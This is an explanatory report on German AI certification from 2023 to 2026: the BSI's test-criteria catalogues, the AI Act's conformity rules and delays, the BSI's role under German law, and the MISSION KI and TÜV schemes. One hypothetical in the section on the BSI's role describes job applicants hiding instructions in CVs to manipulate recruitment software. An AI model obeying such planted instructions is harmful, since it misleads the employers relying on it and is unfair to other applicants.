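In 2025 the BSI warned more specifically that explanations generated after a model has made its decision are unreliable evidence in an assessment. The warning applies to one use that IAIS had proposed for its tools. The 2023 white paper suggests combining fuzzing, visual analysis and RuleCreator to train a simple, understandable model as a stand-in for the original. From the simple model, an assessor might conclude that the pedestrian detector reacts to a person's outline when it actually relies on the pavement in the background. Such a model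 can still help developers decide where to look for faults, but an assessor would need to test the detector itself, for instance with pictures of people away from any pavement.

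## What became of the planned certificate, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 the BSI followed the advice in its own research papers and developed AI test criteria for particular sectors. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act changed the purpose a German certificate could serve, and other organisations began to offer voluntary tests.

### Project 587 and the sector catalogues

On 25 August 2023 the BSI hired adesso, an IT company in Dortmund, to develop criteria for AI in agriculture, under a contract worth €599,510 before tax. The BSI's contract notice, *Projekt 587 Teilprojekt 2* (2023), divides the work into two stages. In the first, adesso draws up criteria and requirements and specifies test methods. In the second, it tries them out on suitable applications to find out how far AI in agriculture can currently be tested, which problems remain and how to solve them. The notice calls for proposals and does not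 mention a certificate.

The agricultural project is called AICRIV-Agrar for short. A similarly named project, AICRIV-Finanz, produced the BSI's catalogue for AI in finance, which the agency published with a study in 2025. According to the consultancy d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, it contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas. The criteria cover security and robustness, transparency, fairness, data quality and governance, among other things. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools and references to standards and to laws such as the AI Act and DORA, the EU's regulation on IT resilience in the financial sector.

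In a hypothetical entry for a bank's fraud detector, the criterion might be that the detector must still recognise fraud when criminals change their behaviour. To test this, an examiner takes 1,000 transfers known to be fraudulent and alters them as a criminal might, for instance by splitting a large sum into several small ones. If the detector catches 920 of the originals but only 780 of the altered ones, the examiner has measured a weakness. The entry would also suggest software for generating the altered transfers and cite the relevant article of the AI Act.

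Accounts differ on how much the catalogue prescribes. According to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), the catalogues define no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. But d-fine says every entry includes test methods. Both could be right if the catalogue suggests methods but leaves the choice to the user. Without thresholds, the bank has to set its own pass mark, as customers do under AIC4.

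The accompanying study explains how the developers derived the criteria from real applications in finance, existing rules and standards, and technical risk assessments. According to d-fine, its main finding is that users can apply the criteria with suitable methods and tools throughout a system's life, from development to monitoring in operation. d-fine gives no figures to support this.

The second catalogue of 2025 is for generative AI, such as chatbots that draft text, in the federal administration. This non-binding guide covers these systems from development to decommissioning and includes guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

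Neither catalogue leads to a certificate. According to usd, the BSI stresses that meeting the criteria does not by itself ensure compliance with the AI Act and is only a "possible contribution" to it. A usd auditor says that such audits are already under way in the financial sector. Banks can therefore have their AI examined against BSI criteria, as cloud providers can under AIC4, which also has no certification procedure.

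The BSI has built up its own staff for this work. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a talk by a BSI official, describes an office in Saarbrücken, open since 2021, with about 30 people and two AI units. One unit works on the security of AI, the other on evaluation methods and consumer protection. The BSI also has a team for AI standards that develops and assesses test criteria, methods and tools. Zertifizierte KI has almost exactly the same task, so by 2025 the BSI did not depend on the project for this work, and it may never have done so.

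### What the AI Act requires

In 2020, Heesen and colleagues left open where to draw the lines between levels of criticality. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets them by law. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places most of its obligations on high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, for example in biometrics, education and employment, or parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Chatbots mainly have to meet transparency rules, and most other AI has no specific requirements.

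A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the legal requirements. In most cases the provider may do this itself. An outside body has to do it if the AI is part of a product that already needs outside testing, according to *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a Fraunhofer white paper by Kutz, Göbels and colleagues that is based on the draft Act. The final Act also provides for outside assessment of some biometric systems.

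After a successful assessment, the provider puts the CE mark on the product to show that it meets European requirements. Kutz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, depending on who checks the system and whether the law requires the check:

| | The provider checks | An independent third party checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Documentation, for instance from a developer who works through the IAIS catalogue | A certificate, for instance for a customer service chatbot |
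| **Required by law** | A CE mark, for instance on software that ranks job applicants | A CE mark that also counts as a certificate, for instance on a medical device |

A CE mark on recruitment software therefore does not mean that anyone independent has examined it, since the evidence behind the mark comes from the company that sells the software.

The Act also leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. It requires good data and risk management, for example, but does not specify exactly what a developer has to do. Kutz and colleagues expected most of these standards in 2025, but the standards were still incomplete in mid-2026.

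The EU responded by postponing the obligations for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee more time. Other parts of the Act already apply, and national market surveillance authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

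In December 2026, anyone designing a certificate for high-risk AI therefore lacked a complete set of standards to test against, and potential customers faced no immediate legal deadline. The delay made waiting sensible, but it also gave voluntary schemes time to establish themselves.

### The BSI's role under German law

Germany's law implementing the AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), best known for regulating telecommunications and energy networks, the main authority for the Act. The agency monitors AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, education and worker management (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also handles complaints and runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can develop and test AI. The financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for AI in finance, and existing product authorities remain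 responsible for AI in their own sectors.

The BSI has a narrower role as the notifying authority for biometric systems only, according to the official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) instead describes the BSI as the notifying authority for high-risk AI systems in general.

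A notifying authority approves the organisations that carry out outside assessments. If a testing company wants to assess facial recognition systems, for example, Germany's national accreditation body evaluates and monitors the company. If the company meets the AI Act's requirements, the BSI authorises it and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. The company then assesses the systems. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, the BSI both recognises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

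The law also gives the BSI three tasks in cybersecurity, which extend to high-risk AI outside biometrics:

- It reports suspected breaches of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the responsible authority.
- It works with the Bundesnetzagentur on joint guidelines for checking these requirements.
- It contributes to European guidelines, standards and technical specifications on the subject.

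For example, the BSI might suspect that applicants can manipulate recruitment software by hiding instructions in their CVs. It would inform the Bundesnetzagentur, which would decide whether to act and would tell the BSI the result of its examination. Under this provision, the BSI can start the process but cannot order the provider to fix the software.

The joint guidelines are probably the BSI's best opportunity to use its experience with test criteria, because authorities will check real products against them. They do not apply to financial companies, for which BaFin has to write separate guidelines in agreement with the Bundesnetzagentur and the BSI. Requiring agreement should limit contradictions between the two sets of guidelines. More generally, Simmons & Simmons criticise the law for lacking a binding way to settle disagreements between authorities.

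All these tasks are formally temporary. They will pass to the market surveillance authority that Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's regulation on the security of digital products. A bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, would make the BSI that authority, so the agency would keep its AI tasks. The upper house raised no objections on 12 June 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026). heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports plans for 95 additional BSI posts for 2026 and 141 by 2029, but these are for the new product security tasks rather than for AI in particular.

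The implementing law gives the BSI a say in who may assess some AI systems and how authorities check their security, but it does not require the agency to issue the general AI certificate that the partners had in mind in 2019.

### The case for voluntary certificates

Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen* that the AI Act does not make a voluntary certificate unnecessary. Their group of 12 includes Maximilian Poretschkin of IAIS and Christine Fuß of DIN, two organisations in Zertifizierte KI. They wrote while the Act was still a draft, but their main argument still applies.

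The argument for a voluntary certificate starts from the limits of the legal assessments. The law requires assessments only for high-risk systems, and most of these need only a self-assessment, which is not a certificate. But people who use low-risk systems also want them to be reliable and secure. The boundary between low and high risk can also be unclear. A smartwatch normally counts as low-risk, but someone might use its data to help diagnose an illness. A voluntary certificate could cover such products and include requirements that go beyond the law, for example on ethical principles.

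The same paper also contains the best objection, which is that customers soon lose track of what each label means if anyone can invent one. Baeva and colleagues cite a study of sustainability labels on large German shopping sites, where only 14% of the labelled products carried a credible seal checked by a third party. Two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where buyers have even less chance of checking a claim.

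They propose common minimum standards and testing by accredited, independent organisations. Like Heesen and colleagues, they want testers to examine both the product and the process, and they consider a product test indispensable in critical uses. They reject self-assessment as a basis for such a certificate because a company might set its standards too low or choose only criteria that suit it.

Different uses carry different risks, so Baeva and colleagues want a separate certification for each use unless the uses are sufficiently similar. This would make the certificate more trustworthy but also more expensive, and small companies might find it hard to afford. Kutz and colleagues interviewed eight AI experts from various industries, who wanted a process that was practical for companies and would not hold back innovation.

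A certificate also helps most when people have a choice, such as when a smartwatch buyer can pick a certified model. A job applicant can hardly refuse the employer's recruitment software, and a company with a weak product can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. Voluntary certificates therefore help distinguish good products in a competitive market, but they are a poor substitute for legal requirements where people cannot opt out.

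### MISSION KI and the TÜV programme

MISSION KI, a federal initiative to promote AI, took up the idea of a voluntary seal in November 2023. The national academy of engineering, acatech, runs the initiative. Its *Mission KI* (2023) reports that the federal government provided €32 million for the whole initiative, which also included AI centres and work on data sharing. Six organisations, not including the BSI, were to develop the quality standards: Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC, the electrical engineering association VDE, TÜV AI Lab, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub.

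While Zertifizierte KI was still running, Fraunhofer IAIS contributed its assessment catalogue to a second plan for a German AI seal, this one from the MISSION KI initiative. In the institute's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Poretschkin named the catalogue as one basis for the new test procedures.

The partners presented the result on 26 November 2025. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes an online testing portal and a quality standard for AI below the high-risk threshold. A company first analyses which properties need protection in its application. The portal then guides it through criteria in six areas, including transparency, reliability and non-discrimination. The company then receives a report on how far its system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

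This is convenient for a start-up that wants to show a customer or investor that it has tested its AI system. But the company can run the whole test itself, so the report is not a certificate as Baeva and colleagues use the term. The original plan was for a seal, whereas VDE describes only the standard, the portal and the report.

The TÜV organisations have come closer to the certificate planned in 2019. On 26 November 2026 they announced that their first joint AI certification programme would begin regular operation in 2027. According to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the trial partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police and CoPilot Pflege. The programme is meant to show independently which quality and safety requirements an AI system meets in actual use.

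It has three parts, called AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, in the trade magazine manage it, reports that companies can choose each part separately and that the amount of evidence they have to provide depends on the application and its risk. This could keep costs down for simple products, but buyers will need to check whether a product has passed all three parts or only some of them.

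The TÜV organisations call the pilot phase a success. They cite their own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary AI certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. Some 55% trusted independent testing organisations to examine AI reliably, compared with 6% for the manufacturers. The TÜV organisations sell the tests, so they have an interest in these figures. But the gap in trust suggests that many people would give more weight to a certificate than to a company's self-assessment.

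The BSI is not one of the pilot partners. Joachim Bühler, the head of the TÜV association, credits the TÜV organisations with developing the criteria. The BSI's earlier research with the association on auditing AI may have indirectly influenced the programme.

### The last phase of Zertifizierte KI

IAIS had meanwhile made AI testing a regular part of its work. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) described Poretschkin's team as an internationally visible centre of expertise and said that companies worldwide were already benefiting from the results of Zertifizierte KI and a related project. The research therefore helped the institute's business even without a certificate.

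According to DIN, Zertifizierte KI was originally due to end in February 2026. After the extension, the partners held the closing event at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn on 7 December. In the accompanying press release, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), the institute lists the main results:

- concrete test criteria for the six fields of the 2019 plan
- a uniform way of specifying what exactly an examiner is to test
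- a test platform and prototype tools for testing models and data
- studies of the economic potential of certification and of its legal, ethical and social conditions

IAIS says the partners tried out the platform and tools with companies from various industries. The project ended with a new edition of the assessment catalogue, which relates its criteria to the AI Act, and a white paper on conformity assessment from the companies' point of view. Readers had downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times since 2021, which shows considerable interest but not how many of them used it to assess a system.

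These results do not include a certificate. The project leader, Fabian Malms, says the partners have created the technical and methodological basis for future laboratories in which companies can develop, test and certify AI. He also argues that the project has already demonstrated trustworthiness "on real systems in real companies". The case for the laboratories is plausible, and the Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox would be one obvious place to use the test platform. But the tools are prototypes, and someone still has to fund and run the laboratories and decide what counts as a pass.

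The technology has also changed since the project began. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, AI systems increasingly use other software, make decisions and control processes on their own. A pedestrian detector is difficult to test, but its task is fixed. An AI agent that books travel may move through several websites differently each time, so an examiner has to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single outputs. Poretschkin considers the project's results an excellent starting point for securing such systems.

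The release lists the BSI as a full member of the consortium, alongside IAIS, the universities and DIN, but DIN's project page describes the BSI as an associated partner. IAIS credits the test criteria to all the partners and does not identify a specific contribution by the BSI.
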